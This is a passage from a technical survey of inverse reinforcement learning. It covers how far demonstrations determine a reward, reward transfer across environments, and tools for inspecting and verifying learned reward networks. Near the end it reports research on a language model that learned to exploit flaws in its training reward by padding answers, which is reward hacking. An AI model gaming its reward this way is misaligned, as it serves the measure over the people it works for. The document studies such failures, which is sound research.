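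f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the noise level, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The formula gives the log-probability reward that AIRL's f converges to when v = 0 and λ = 1, and the true reward when v equals the true values. The policy contains no information about which v is right.

With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward has 64 numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy gives four action probabilities in each state, but they must sum to 1, so it supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 48 in all. That leaves 16 unknowns, one for each state. More demonstrations would make the estimates of the 48 numbers more precise, but would not narrow down the 16 unknowns.

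Skalse and colleagues extend this to rewards that also depend on the next state. A noisy expert's policy then determines the reward only up to potential shaping and redistribution between successor states. Recorded trajectories leave slightly more ambiguity because they contain no information about transitions the expert could never reach.

A flawless expert reveals much less about the reward than a noisy one. If a driver takes the local road on 2 mornings in 10, the frequency measures how much worse that road is. If the driver never takes it, the road's reward could be −2.4 or −240. In states that the flawless expert never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make a detour there worthwhile. The trajectories of an optimal expert are among the most ambiguous of the many kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues compare. Judgements about pairs of short fragments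 of behaviour can narrow down the reward much further. If the judge's errors follow the assumed formula exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

These results assume perfect data from experts who fit the model. Real experts don't quite fit it, which Skalse and colleagues list among the limits of their analysis. But the ambiguity in demonstrations is harmless if someone only wants a good policy in the original environment, since every candidate reward leads to an optimal policy there.

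### When a state-only reward is enough

Fu and colleagues use a stricter standard than equivalence for rewards that must work in a new environment. They call a learned reward *disentangled* from the dynamics, with respect to a true reward and a set of possible dynamics, if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. The shaped reward in the three-state world is disentangled if the set contains only the original dynamics, but not if it also includes the swap.

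Their main theorem gives conditions under which one environment is enough. Suppose the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, the learned reward produces the right policy in the training environment, and the dynamics satisfy a *decomposability* condition. Then the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics.

The argument starts from the fact that the two rewards can differ only by shaping:

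r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so the average potential of the next state can't depend on it either. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two such states linked, and if x is linked to y and y to z, they also count x as linked to z. Decomposability means that every state is linked to every other. The potential must then be the same everywhere, so the two rewards can differ only by a constant.

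An argument that Cao and colleagues give for the general case shows that the three-state world doesn't meet this condition. A and B are linked, since S leads to both. S is linked to neither, because no state leads both to S and to one of the others. This doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues, who use the example for a different purpose. Without the condition, different state-only rewards can give each loop the same total. The true reward is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B, and an alternative is 5 in S, −4 in A and −6 in B. Every path alternates between S and one of the other two, so under both rewards a loop through A earns +1 and a loop through B earns −1.

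This alternative still produces the right behaviour even when a and b are swapped. It fails if the agent can also wait in S, because waiting earns 5 per step under the alternative and the agent never leaves. Under the true reward, waiting earns nothing, so looping through A is better. If the expert had been able to wait during the demonstrations, its choice not to would have ruled out the alternative. Fu and colleagues mention adding such self-transitions as one way to satisfy their condition.

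The assumption that the true reward depends only on the state is harder to satisfy. The Pittsburgh taxi model had a penalty for each kind of turn, and a turn is an action. A state-only reward can't represent that penalty unless the state includes the turn just taken. A robot that should save energy presents the same problem. The theorem doesn't apply in such cases, however well the training goes.

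Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. This is too strong as stated, because shaping based on the actual next state preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics but produces a reward that also depends on the next state. Their proof uses the three-state example, which covers only rewards that depend on the action.

Cao and colleagues also found a gap in the main theorem. Linked states are not always enough when outcomes are random. In an environment with only one action, which can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. The correct requirement is that if, in each state, a potential's average next value is the same for every action, then the potential must be constant. This reduces to decomposability when the dynamics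 are deterministic. When outcomes are random, it also requires actions that differ enough in where they lead.

Two later papers replace the condition with a requirement that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's actions. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) support the change with a chain of three states that are linked even though the rank is too low. The middle state leads to each of the three with probability ⅓, and the agent can never leave either end. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that large random environments almost always have the required rank, and that AIRL's theory is therefore sound in practice.

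The rank of P − I can't show whether AIRL has found the true reward, because P averages over the expert's actions. Suppose there are two states, and every action leads to each of them with probability ½. The rank is 1, as required, but the actions make no difference, so the expert's behaviour carries no information about the reward. In the chain, the rank is too low, but the reward can still be identifiable. Suppose the middle state offers three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the expert picks them equally often. P is the same as before, but a state-only reward is identifiable by Cao and colleagues' criterion.

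### Learning from several environments

If the true reward may depend on actions, one environment isn't enough, but two can be. Suppose we watch a noisy expert in the three-state world both before and after the swap. Let x be the reward for action a minus the reward for action b, and let y be the reward for returning from A minus the reward for returning from B. From the expert's odds of choosing a over b, we can infer that x + y = 2 before the swap and x − y = −2 after it, so x = 0 and y = 2, as in the true reward. The shaped reward has x = 2 and y = 0, which fits the first environment but not the second. The level of S relative to A and B is still undetermined, because the agent still can't wait.

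Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics, or different discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the experts differ enough. The test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, with a block of rows for each action, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the experts' discount factors and T₁ and T₂ their transition probabilities. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 cells, two experts were enough to identify the reward up to a constant when one expert's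 moves went astray 20% of the time and the other's 40% of the time.

A known deadline can help in a similar way, even with one expert and one environment. Only immediate rewards matter close to the deadline, so changes in the expert's behaviour over time help separate immediate rewards from later ones. This works in a world where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B, because its loops take two or three steps. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline of seven steps is enough there if the learner also knows the reward at the end. In the world of S, A and B, this fails however long the deadline is, because every loop takes two steps.

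Some preferences cannot be recovered from behaviour, however many experts are observed. A driver may hate Mondays, but no choice of route changes the day, so the preference never affects the route. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable whenever the state includes such an *exogenous* variable, one that the agent's actions do not affect. These variables are common in economic models. In a model of a firm's investment with random productivity shocks, identification required a matrix rank of 799, but the rank was 552. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities made it exactly identifiable.

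Users often don't need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from two environments is safe to use in a third exactly when an expert in the third would add no new information about the reward. They tested this on a grid with wind that the agent couldn't control. Four experts under different wind patterns were not enough to identify the reward, but a fifth would have added no information. The recovered reward still produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

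All of these rank conditions assume that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the conditions can be badly misleading when it doesn't. Their example has two states, and the true reward favours state 1. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in another a single action has a tiny effect. This pair of environments passes the rank test however small that effect is. But the experts in both environments act almost at random, so the negated reward, which favours the other state, explains their behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, an agent trained on the negated reward learns to leave.

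They propose replacing the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that can't be detected from demonstrations form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. If the subspaces of two environments meet at a small angle, some changes are almost undetectable in both. If the angle is wide enough and the demonstrations are accurate enough, they can guarantee that the learned reward will transfer to any dynamics. With a single expert, they can guarantee this only for small changes in the dynamics.

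The environments should therefore be chosen carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose them. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment where its remaining uncertainty could hurt performance most. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to transfer equally well. Its guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so they don't cover reward networks that learn their own features.

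### Reading one reward out of many

A learned reward is one member of an equivalence class, and which member it is depends on the training run rather than the expert. In the three-state world, setting the potential Φ to 100 at A and zero elsewhere makes the reward +100 for going to A and −99 for leaving it. On a plot of these rewards, leaving A looks like the worst step, though it is the only one with a positive true reward. The agent behaves exactly as before. Two networks trained on the same demonstrations could differ this much and still produce identical policies.

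Two rewards with nearly identical outputs can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for finishing a job, which ends the task, and 0 for each step it waits. If the reward for waiting rises to 0.01, no output changes by more than 0.01. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting forever is now worth 1, more than the 0.5 for finishing, so the optimal robot never finishes. Cao and colleagues note more generally that an optimal agent's choices don't vary smoothly with the reward. Because comparing raw outputs is a poor way to compare rewards, researchers have developed methods that replace a reward with a simpler one from the same class, or measure distances between classes.

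A linear reward, a decision tree or a Python function can be shaped just as easily as a neural network. Fu and colleagues stored the reward in a table for their 16-state problems, and AIRL still returned a shaped reward. The shaped reward from the three-state world is one line of code that adds 1 for action a in state S and subtracts 1 for action b. Anyone who reads that line can predict that the agent will keep choosing a after the swap, but not that the expert would have switched to b.

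## Inspecting a trained reward network

Michaud and colleagues argue for inspecting a reward before an agent trains on it, using the example of a reward learned from human driving that favors braking whenever the dashboard brake light is on. Drivers brake because of the traffic, but the light is on in every recorded case of braking, so this reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. A large weight on "brake light" would reveal the mistake in a linear reward, while finding it in a neural network takes a deliberate search.

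### What makes a reward opaque

People may call a reward network a black box for any of three reasons. The most familiar is that its learned features have no names. The taxi model had a weight for each kind of turn, but a hidden unit in a network combines its inputs in a way that nobody chose or labelled. Even when the inputs have names, such as a road's average speed, potholes and accident history, the hidden layers mix them, so no single number in the network is the weight on potholes.

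Raw inputs such as pixels also make a reward network hard to inspect. The Atari rewards that Michaud and colleagues studied take four stacked greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers. A pixel that shows the ball in one frame can show background in the next. Because pixels have no fixed meaning, even a linear reward would be hard to interpret if its features were pixels.

The remaining difficulty, which affects every kind of reward, is interpreting the output. A reward value is meaningful only relative to other values, so someone could know exactly which inputs produced the −99 for leaving A in the three-state world and still misjudge what the agent will do.

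### Gradients, blurring and invented inputs

The first tools that researchers tried on reward networks came from image classification, and they deal mainly with raw inputs. *Gradient saliency* asks how much the reward would change if one input changed very slightly:

saliency of input i = |∂R/∂xᵢ|

Training a network already requires gradients, so computing the gradient of the reward with respect to the input takes almost no extra computation. For an image, the result is a second image that is brighter where the reward is more sensitive to the input. In the driving example, a bright patch over the dashboard would be a reason to suspect the learned reward.

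A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so a saliency map based on gradients can miss inputs that matter. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two lamps is lit. When both are lit, slightly dimming one doesn't change the output, so the map shows neither lamp as important.

An *occlusion map* uses larger changes. It blurs one patch of the image, records how far the reward moves, and repeats this across the whole image:

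importance of a patch = |R(image) − R(image with that patch blurred)|

Blurring suits Atari games, where the important objects usually cover many pixels. It hides an object's exact position and, with stacked frames, its motion. It would still miss the lamps because it hides only one at a time.

Blurring a patch also creates an image unlike any in the training data. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which examined saliency maps for game-playing policies, warns that the network's output may not be well defined on such images. The paper treats the maps as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests.

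Michaud and colleagues take the same view and test their hypotheses with handmade *counterfactual inputs*. To test whether a driving reward depends on the brake light, one could take an image of a car braking, paint out the light, and see whether the reward falls. This gives a much clearer answer than a map, but someone has to think of the hypothesis first. They also tried four other standard methods of dividing credit among inputs, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these performed poorly.

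### A network that learned the wrong rule

Their first experiment used an 11 × 11 grid. At the start of each episode, a goal appeared in either the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the agent earned 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The reward network received an image from before each step and one from after it.

The environment's code computes the true reward by checking whether the agent now covers a goal that was visible before the step, which requires both images. But the gradients were large almost exclusively in the second image, so the network could not be following that rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the step and 1 if none is. The two rules always give the same output in the training data, because the agent hides the only goal by standing on it.

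They then made transitions on which the rules disagree:

| Invented transition | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Strongly negative |

The first two rows confirm the guess, but the third shows that it was incomplete, because the guess predicts a reward of 0 and the actual reward is negative. A reward that starts at 1 and falls as more goals come into view would fit all three rows. The saliency map could not have revealed this because it showed only the size of the gradient, so it couldn't distinguish a network that rewards visible goals from one that penalises them.

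In a world with two goals, where one would expect such a reward to fail, agents trained on it did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's outputs were wrong there. It gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values the rest of the time, where the true reward gives 1 and 0. But reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, which was enough to train the agents.

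Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment where the learned reward would fail. If touching some object removed all the goals, the network would reward the agent for touching it, but the agent would receive no true reward. They did not test this case, but it follows from the first row of the table.

### The score display in Seaquest

The Atari experiments produced a more ordinary mistake. The true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, the occlusion maps showed that the network depended mostly on the ball's position. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended most consistently on the score display.

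In Seaquest, the score display changes as soon as the reward arrives, so the network could predict the reward by detecting that those pixels had changed, without recognising digits or submarines. Breakout also has a score display, but it changes one step after the reward arrives, so it can't help the network predict that reward.

When Michaud and colleagues erased the score, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became very noisy, as the maps had suggested. They then trained agents for 10 million steps on each reward, with and without the display, and measured the true return:

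| Game | Score display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The returns don't match the maps, which suggest that removing the score display should have hurt the Seaquest reward more than the Breakout reward. With the learned rewards, the agents' return fell by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout. The agents also see the screen, and removing the display lowered returns even under the true reward, by 47% in Seaquest and 28% in Breakout. The comparison therefore mixes damage to the reward with damage to the agent's view. The table gives a single return for each case, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

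In Breakout, the more worrying case, the network attended to the ball, as it should, and output 0 and 1 at the right moments, but agents trained on its rewards earned only 39% of the return earned by agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the network was trained only on an expert's games. An agent that is just starting to learn reaches many screens that the expert never saw, and training had not corrected the network's outputs on those screens.

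### What these networks were trained on

Michaud and colleagues trained each of these networks by ordinary regression on the true reward for every transition, not by inverse reinforcement learning. They expected this to produce more accurate rewards than learning from noisy human data, and were struck that the networks still learned odd rules.

The mistakes come from training data in which two rules always give the same answer, such as "the agent scored" and "the score display changed". They can't come from the ambiguity of demonstrations, because the networks were given the correct answer for every training example. The same problem arises when rewards are learned from demonstrations, which provide less information for solving it. But the experiments don't measure how often AIRL, for example, would learn to rely on a score display.

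Regression also made the inspection easier. The target was the reward without shaping, so any dependence on something irrelevant was a mistake. AIRL's f instead converges to an advantage, which should depend on where each action leads. A map of f would therefore highlight parts of the image that have nothing to do with the expert's preferences, and someone would have to work out which of these were harmless.

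In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) had already made occlusion maps of Atari rewards learned from demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, uses 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best to train a network to give better games higher total rewards. They masked the score and the number of lives before training so that the network couldn't use them. To make the maps, they took the frames with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, covered 3 × 3 patches with the background colour, and recorded how the predicted reward changed.

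Many of the maps looked sensible. In Breakout the network responded mainly to the remaining bricks, and in Seaquest to the submarine and nearby enemies. Brown and colleagues concluded that the networks seemed to learn relevant features, though they could not interpret some of the maps for Hero and Q*bert.

A reward network's map can look sensible even when agents trained on its reward perform badly. In the lowest-rated frame from Hero, a bomb kills the player and leaves a wall standing. The network responded to the character, the explosion and the wall, which all seem relevant, but agents trained on the reward scored 0, while the best demonstration had scored 13,235. The failure may be partly due to the agents' training, since Hero requires them to navigate a maze and balance several objectives.

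A follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), adds a simple check that doesn't require a heat map. Atari players usually score more the longer they survive, so a learned reward might only be a bonus for staying alive. The researchers tested this by training agents on a constant reward of +1 per step. These agents did moderately well on several games, but they beat agents trained on the learned reward only on Pong and did not learn to play Enduro or Seaquest. The researchers also cite heat maps as evidence that their network responds to details correlated with the true reward. The heat maps are weaker evidence because Seaquest's score display is also correlated with the true reward.

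### Changes that make no difference

Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the saliency maps flag serious changes in a reward but also many that affect no policy. Multiplying every output by 1,000 doesn't change the agent's behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely alter the outputs but completely change what the agent does. A saliency map measures only the size of a change, so it gives the multiplication far more importance than the swap.

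Michaud and colleagues warn that these methods, though described as "conservative", can also miss real problems and give engineers a false sense of security. The Hero and Breakout rewards show how this could happen. The researchers conclude that interpreting rewards may need different tools from interpreting policies, ones that account for which differences matter to an agent.

### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

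Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, responded with such a tool. If many rewards produce the same behaviour, they argue, one should look for the simplest of them and inspect that one. They search over potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics:

choose Φ to minimise J(r′), where r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

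Here r is the learned reward, and J is a function that is low when a reward is easy to understand. In large environments, Φ is a small neural network, which gradient descent adjusts until J stops falling. The method only evaluates r on transitions, so r can be a network, a table or a program.

Jenner and Gleave tried two costs. The *sparsity* cost favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, so that a person has only a few values to consider. The *smoothness* cost favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, so that a person can follow a trend:

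J_sparse = average of |r′| over transitions

J_smooth = average of |r′ now − r′ at the next step|

They also tried versions that replace |x| with log(1 + |x|), which puts relatively less weight on a few large values. A reward can be easy to understand without being sparse or smooth, so they suggest minimising several costs separately and showing the user all the results.

In the three-state world with Φ(A) = 100, the four rewards are +100 for going to A, −99 for leaving A, 0 for going to B and −1 for leaving B. Their average absolute value is 50. Undoing the shaping changes the rewards to 0, +1, 0 and −1, which lowers the average to 0.5, and no other potential can lower it further. It is now easy to see that loops through A are good and loops through B are bad. The minimum is not unique, since +1 for arriving at A gives the same average as +1 for leaving it, but this doesn't matter because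 the two are equivalent.

The method worked very well on rewards that Jenner and Gleave had deliberately complicated. On a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal, they added shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time. It also recovered a denser reward that favoured a particular path. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, the method removed two simple shapings exactly, apart from a constant, and greatly simplified a more complex one.

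Learned rewards were harder to simplify. In mountain car, rewards learned from synthetic comparisons between pairs of trajectory fragments became much simpler but remained noisy. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, because the search had produced noise-free results from shaped versions of the true reward. On the grid, the rewards learned from comparisons stayed very noisy. The rewards that AIRL learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and the search found no shaping that removed the difference.

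### A table that nobody could understand

In their grid experiments, Jenner and Gleave had AIRL store a separate number for each transition instead of using a neural network. They plotted every number, with five values per square for staying put or moving in each direction. Although the squares had obvious meanings, the reward still made no sense to a reader, even after the search for a simpler equivalent.

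AIRL's table was the opposite of the black boxes that Sapora and colleagues want to replace with code, but it was still hard to interpret because its values followed no simple rule. Copying them into a program would have meant writing hundreds of arbitrary constants. This weakens the claim that neural networks are what makes learned rewards opaque.

This may be partly because the demonstrations came from an expert policy, which takes only some of the possible transitions. The data provide little information about the reward for the rest, but the plot gives every transition equal space. Jenner and Gleave conclude that AIRL had not learned a complicated but valid version of the true reward. If they are right, the inspection succeeded, because it correctly showed that the reward was bad.

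The result comes from one small environment with two different goals, and it doesn't show that networks are harmless. Unnamed features, and often raw inputs, make a network harder to inspect, in addition to any problem with the reward values themselves. The problem is visible in a bad table, but Michaud and colleagues needed a saliency map, a guess and several invented images to find out that their grid network was counting goals. Removing the network would have made that error easier to find, but would not have made AIRL's table more coherent.

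Jenner and Gleave also point out a problem with their notion of equivalence. Shaping preserves the optimal policy but can make it much easier or harder for an algorithm to find, so an agent trained on the original reward might behave differently from what the simplified version suggests. Their notion is also too strict for some purposes, because a user who cares about only one environment could accept a wider range of changes, which might allow a simpler reward.

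### Comparing pairs of trajectories

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward through behaviour, rather than through its inputs or values as the methods above do. The method shows the user two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward of each. If a car earns +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving toward the next lane, the user might guess that the reward penalises swerving.

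Users would learn little from most pairs of trajectories, so Wehner and colleagues score pairs on six criteria. A good pair has a large difference in reward, similar behaviour, and little overlap with pairs the user has already seen. It also starts at a moment when the choice of action matters, shows an alternative that a policy trained on the reward might plausibly take, and is short. One algorithm searches for good pairs with a version of Monte Carlo tree search. A faster one forces the agent to deviate from its usual policy for three steps, then lets it follow that policy again.

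They tested this on a reward that AIRL had learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a small simulated burning building. The true reward was 10 for each of seven people rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. In place of human users, they trained a second neural network on 800 explanations and used it to predict the reward of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with AIRL's outputs, so they accounted for at most about a third of the variation. Explanations from the tree search worked best, and randomly generated ones did much worse.

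It's unclear how well a person would learn from these explanations. Few people would read 800 of them, but a person might learn much more from each one. The second network also received 46 hand-designed features, such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher, so it started with the kind of human-readable concepts that a reward network lacks. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no human users and only one learned reward. They also describe that reward as noisy, with different values for apparently similar situations, much like the AIRL tables on the grid.

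Shaping also complicates these comparisons. The two trajectories share a starting state, so its potential cancels, but they usually end in different states. With γ = 1, the difference between their total rewards is the difference in true reward plus the difference in potential between their end states. The best explanations averaged fewer than three steps, which leaves little true reward to outweigh the potential. A user could easily mistake a state that is close to something good for one that is good itself. Jenner and Gleave suggest simplifying the reward before applying any other method, which might reduce the problem.

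### Fitting a simpler model

Another approach replaces the network with a *surrogate*, a simple model trained to copy its outputs. According to Michaud and colleagues, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos (2019) fitted decision trees to a reward function to rank features by their importance across the whole environment. They then ranked features by their importance near a single state using LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs there. They argued that if the two rankings agreed closely, one could trust them as an explanation.

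Michaud and colleagues object that the network may contain faults that the surrogate leaves out, and these could be the very faults that matter for safety. Jenner and Gleave add that a surrogate will usually not be equivalent to the original reward. The three-state world shows how badly this can go wrong:

| Step | Learned reward | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | +100 | +100 |
| A back to S | −99 | −100 |
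| S to B | 0 | 0 |
| B back to S | −1 | 0 |

The surrogate is simpler than the learned reward and explains 99.99% of the variance in it. But under the learned reward, a loop through A earns +1 and a loop through B earns −1, while under the surrogate both earn 0. The surrogate reproduces the shaping almost perfectly but omits the preference for A over B, which is the only preference in the learned reward. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate would lead to the same behaviour.

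Surrogates can still help find a particular mistake. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) consider a car whose training data shows dogs only with their owners. Several rewards fit this data, including one under which the car stops for people and ignores dogs. If a tester asks for an explanation of the reward in a scene where a person is walking a dog, a low weight on "dog" suggests that the car won't stop for a dog without an owner, even though no such case appears in the data.

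In their system, the tester examines explanations of this kind and rejects those that give the wrong reasons. The tester then says which of two alternative explanations is better, and the learner looks for a reward that fits both the ranked trajectories and these judgements. They compared gradients, LIME and saliency maps in five small environments, two of which used neural rewards:

| Average return in new situations | Trajectories only | With gradients | With LIME | With saliency maps | True reward |
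|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and pedestrians (linear) | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Choosing safe roads (neural) | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins (neural) | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Saliency maps made the dog reward much worse because they show only the size of each gradient, so they revealed that dogs mattered but not whether stopping for them was good or bad. For a linear reward with d features, this leaves up to 2ᵈ possible combinations of signs for the weights, while one signed gradient gives every weight. A neural reward's gradient describes the reward at only one state, and the neural rewards needed 256 judgements, compared with 64 for the linear ones.

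These results are encouraging for rewards inferred from ranked trajectories, though the environments were small and all had named features. A tester can recognise that the feature "dog" has the wrong weight, but it is much less clear what they could say about a gradient over 28,224 pixels.

### Features inside the network

Researchers have recently tried to label the features a network has learned. Their main tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They then look at the inputs that activate an item most strongly and try to label it. *SAFER* (2025) uses this method to find safety-related features in reward models for language models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the dictionary into the reward model itself, so that each score can be traced to a few features.

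Reward networks are well suited to this in one respect, because the last step is usually a weighted sum, r = w·h + b, where h is the activity of the final layer. If h is a sum of dictionary items, then so is the reward, and each item has a fixed weight, as in the taxi model. However, the items are not guaranteed to mean anything, and a label describes only the examples that someone examined.

An exact breakdown of a reward score by component can still fail to show which components affect the score most. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) divided the scores of two large reward models among their 64 components, then measured the effect of replacing each component's activity on a preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. In one case, the last layer made the largest contribution,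 5.60, but replacing the first layer's activity had the largest effect, 30.31.

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, since parallel paths can make up for the loss of a late component but no later layer can recover what an early layer supplied. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the small effects of tampering with the last layer, because no later layer can react to the change. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the practical advice to use contributions to form a hypothesis and then intervene to test it is sound, and it matches what Michaud and colleagues recommend for saliency maps.

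The reward models in these three papers learned from human judgements about pairs of answers, not from demonstrations. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward that explains how a language model changed during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a reward network is given one answer from the version after reinforcement learning and several from the version before, and learns to score the later version's answer highest. The later version's answers therefore serve as the demonstrations.

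Beigi and colleagues knew the reward used to train the later version, so they could check the inferred reward against it. Across five reward models, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden layer and looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to answers that exploited flaws in the original reward. For a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features and sorted them into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

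The inferred reward has its own ambiguity because training compares only answers to the same prompt. Adding the same number to all the scores for one prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. This is the equivalent of shaping for a model that makes a single choice per prompt. A feature that responds only to the prompt could therefore contribute a lot to the score without affecting which answer is preferred, and its weight would be as uninformative as the −99 in the three-state world.

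The method also needs about 100 to 500 examples of the misbehaviour to find the features responsible, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge limits its use against unanticipated faults. None of these four papers analyses the internals of a reward network learned from human or robot demonstrations, the kind that GAIL and AIRL were designed for.

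## Verifying a reward when the true one is unknown

To verify a reward is to establish that it rewards what someone intended. Michaud and colleagues could tell that their grid network had learned the wrong rule because the environment's code computes the true reward. The people who most need inverse reinforcement learning have no such code, and their difficulty amounts to an argument:

1. People use IRL when nobody can write the reward down.
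2. Checking a learned reward requires a standard to check it against.
3. The remaining standard is the demonstrations, and many different rewards fit them equally well.
4. So a good fit to the demonstrations does not verify the reward.

The conclusion is right, but the premises don't rule out every check. Someone who can't write down a reward may still know a lot about it. For example, a passenger who couldn't list everything that makes a good drive still knows that the car should stop for a dog. Researchers testing a method rather than a particular reward can also choose a task whose reward they know.

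A learned reward can be checked without a complete reward to compare it with. If a passenger judges that the car should stop for a dog, that is enough to reject any reward under which the car drives on. A reward that passes this test might still make the car behave wrongly around a cyclist, so the judgement isn't enough to accept it.

The claim about demonstrations is the most secure of the three. Demonstrations by experts in several different environments can remove much of the ambiguity, but more data from the same source may not help at all. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, learned rewards from ranked trajectories in five small environments, most of which had misleading patterns in the training data. In a route-planning task, for example, most roads with good mobile reception also had a bad accident record. The learned rewards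 predicted the training rankings almost perfectly in all five environments, but did worse in new situations. Going from 2 to 2,048 demonstrations didn't fix this. Accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 demonstrations for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural ones, because the extra trajectories repeated the same patterns.

Testing the reward on held-out demonstrations has the same weakness. It can show that the reward is accurate for the kind of behaviour in the recordings, but an agent that optimises the reward will reach situations the recordings don't cover.

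### Training a policy and watching it

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it can lead researchers to accept a bad reward or reject a good one.

A wrong reward can still produce the right behavior. Suppose an agent can reach three places, and the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later closes, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Watching the agent while A was open could not have revealed this error, because its behavior depended only on which place ranked first.

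A good reward can also fail because the training algorithm doesn't optimise it well. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, using six different rewards, and scored every agent on the true one. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 9.61, while the averages for the other five rewards ranged from 10.8 to 12.2. Judging the rewards by the resulting policies would therefore have ranked the correct one last. The other rewards probably did better because most of them included shaping, which gave the agents more guidance on the way to the goal.

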